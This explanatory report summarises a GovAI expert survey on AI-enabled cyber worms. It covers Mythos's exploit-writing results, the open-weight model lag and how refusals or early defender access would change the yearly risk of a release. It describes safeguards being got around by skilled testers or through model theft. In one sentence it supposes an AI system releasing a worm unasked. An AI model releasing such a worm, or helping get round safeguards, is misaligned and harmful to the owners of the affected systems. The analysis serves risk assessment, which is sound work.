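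When Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, the model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 for the same flaws. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows. It finished the first 31 minutes after the patch was released. An attacker that fast could strike before most owners had installed the patch.

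None of the exploits Anthropic described met every condition in GovAI's definition of an elite exploit. The closest gave full control of machines running FreeBSD without any action by a user, but the definition requires software that runs on at least 10 million systems, and FreeBSD runs on far fewer. Anthropic's results also came from expert teams that could spend heavily on computing, so they don't show what a lone hacker could do with the same model.

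The likelihood of a release depends as much on who can use the most capable models as on what those models can do. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organizations that defend computer systems. Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would already give TA2 hackers the ability described in the survey. They cite an estimate that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If the same lag applies to hacking, a comparable open model could appear around the end of 2026, several years before either median forecast.

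### What would change for a self-directing worm?

Like the University of Toronto prototype, a self-directing worm might not need an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti say that worms that combine many weaker exploits, or that rewrite themselves after release, could become possible earlier than the one they modeled. Their low estimates of individuals' capability could therefore be falsely reassuring about self-directing worms.

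States that worry about blowback could become less willing to release such a weapon, unless they trust its built-in limits too much. Hackers who want attention or chaos have no such reason to hesitate. The figures for TA1 and TA2 are therefore probably a better guide to self-directing worms than the figures for states.

The damage range is the part of the model that applies least well to self-directing worms. Such a worm could last longer than WannaCry, since no single patch would stop it, but it might spread more slowly. It also might not damage data, in which case the survey's definition wouldn't cover it.

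The model also omits accidental releases, such as a worm escaping during testing, because willingness applies only to deliberate releases. Nor do any of the five classes include an AI system that releases a worm without anyone asking it to.

### What safeguards would change

The survey compared three ways of releasing an AI model that can develop elite exploits. In the riskiest, the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, with no safeguards. In the second, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and trains it to refuse dangerous requests. In the third, the developer gives selected defenders unrestricted access for four months, while everyone else gets the restricted version, and then publishes the model openly. The defenders would be Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security testers.

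The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each alternative would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect.

Refusals would mainly stop TA1 and TA2 attackers. The survey asked respondents to assume that ten skilled testers could find a way around all the safeguards in two months, an effort well within the means of a state. Many respondents also worried that sophisticated attackers would steal the model, remove its safeguards and sell exploits to others. Individual hackers could then buy exploits they couldn't get from the original model.

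The value of refusals depends on the disputed willingness figures. If refusals kept TA2 out and only states remained capable, the yearly chance of a release would fall from 86 to 7 percent on the GovAI figures, but only from 96 to 72 percent on the experts'. On the superforecasters' figures, it matters most whether refusals would also stop criminal gangs and terrorist groups (TA3), because the chance is 22 percent if only states are capable but 92 percent if TA3 is too.

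Early access for defenders could help against every class of attacker, including states, because none of them can use a flaw once it is repaired. It works only if defenders find the flaws that attackers would have used. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and some thought the later open release would undo much of the benefit. Software makers can now write patches faster with AI, but owners still have to install them. Halstead and Righetti think it takes between two weeks and three months for 90 percent of owners of widely used software to do so. A flaw that defenders found in the third month might then still be unpatched on many machines when the model became public.

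Neither policy would do much against a worm that runs on an existing open model and enters through weak passwords or old, unpatched flaws. Defenders already know about those weaknesses, but the machines' owners haven't fixed them.
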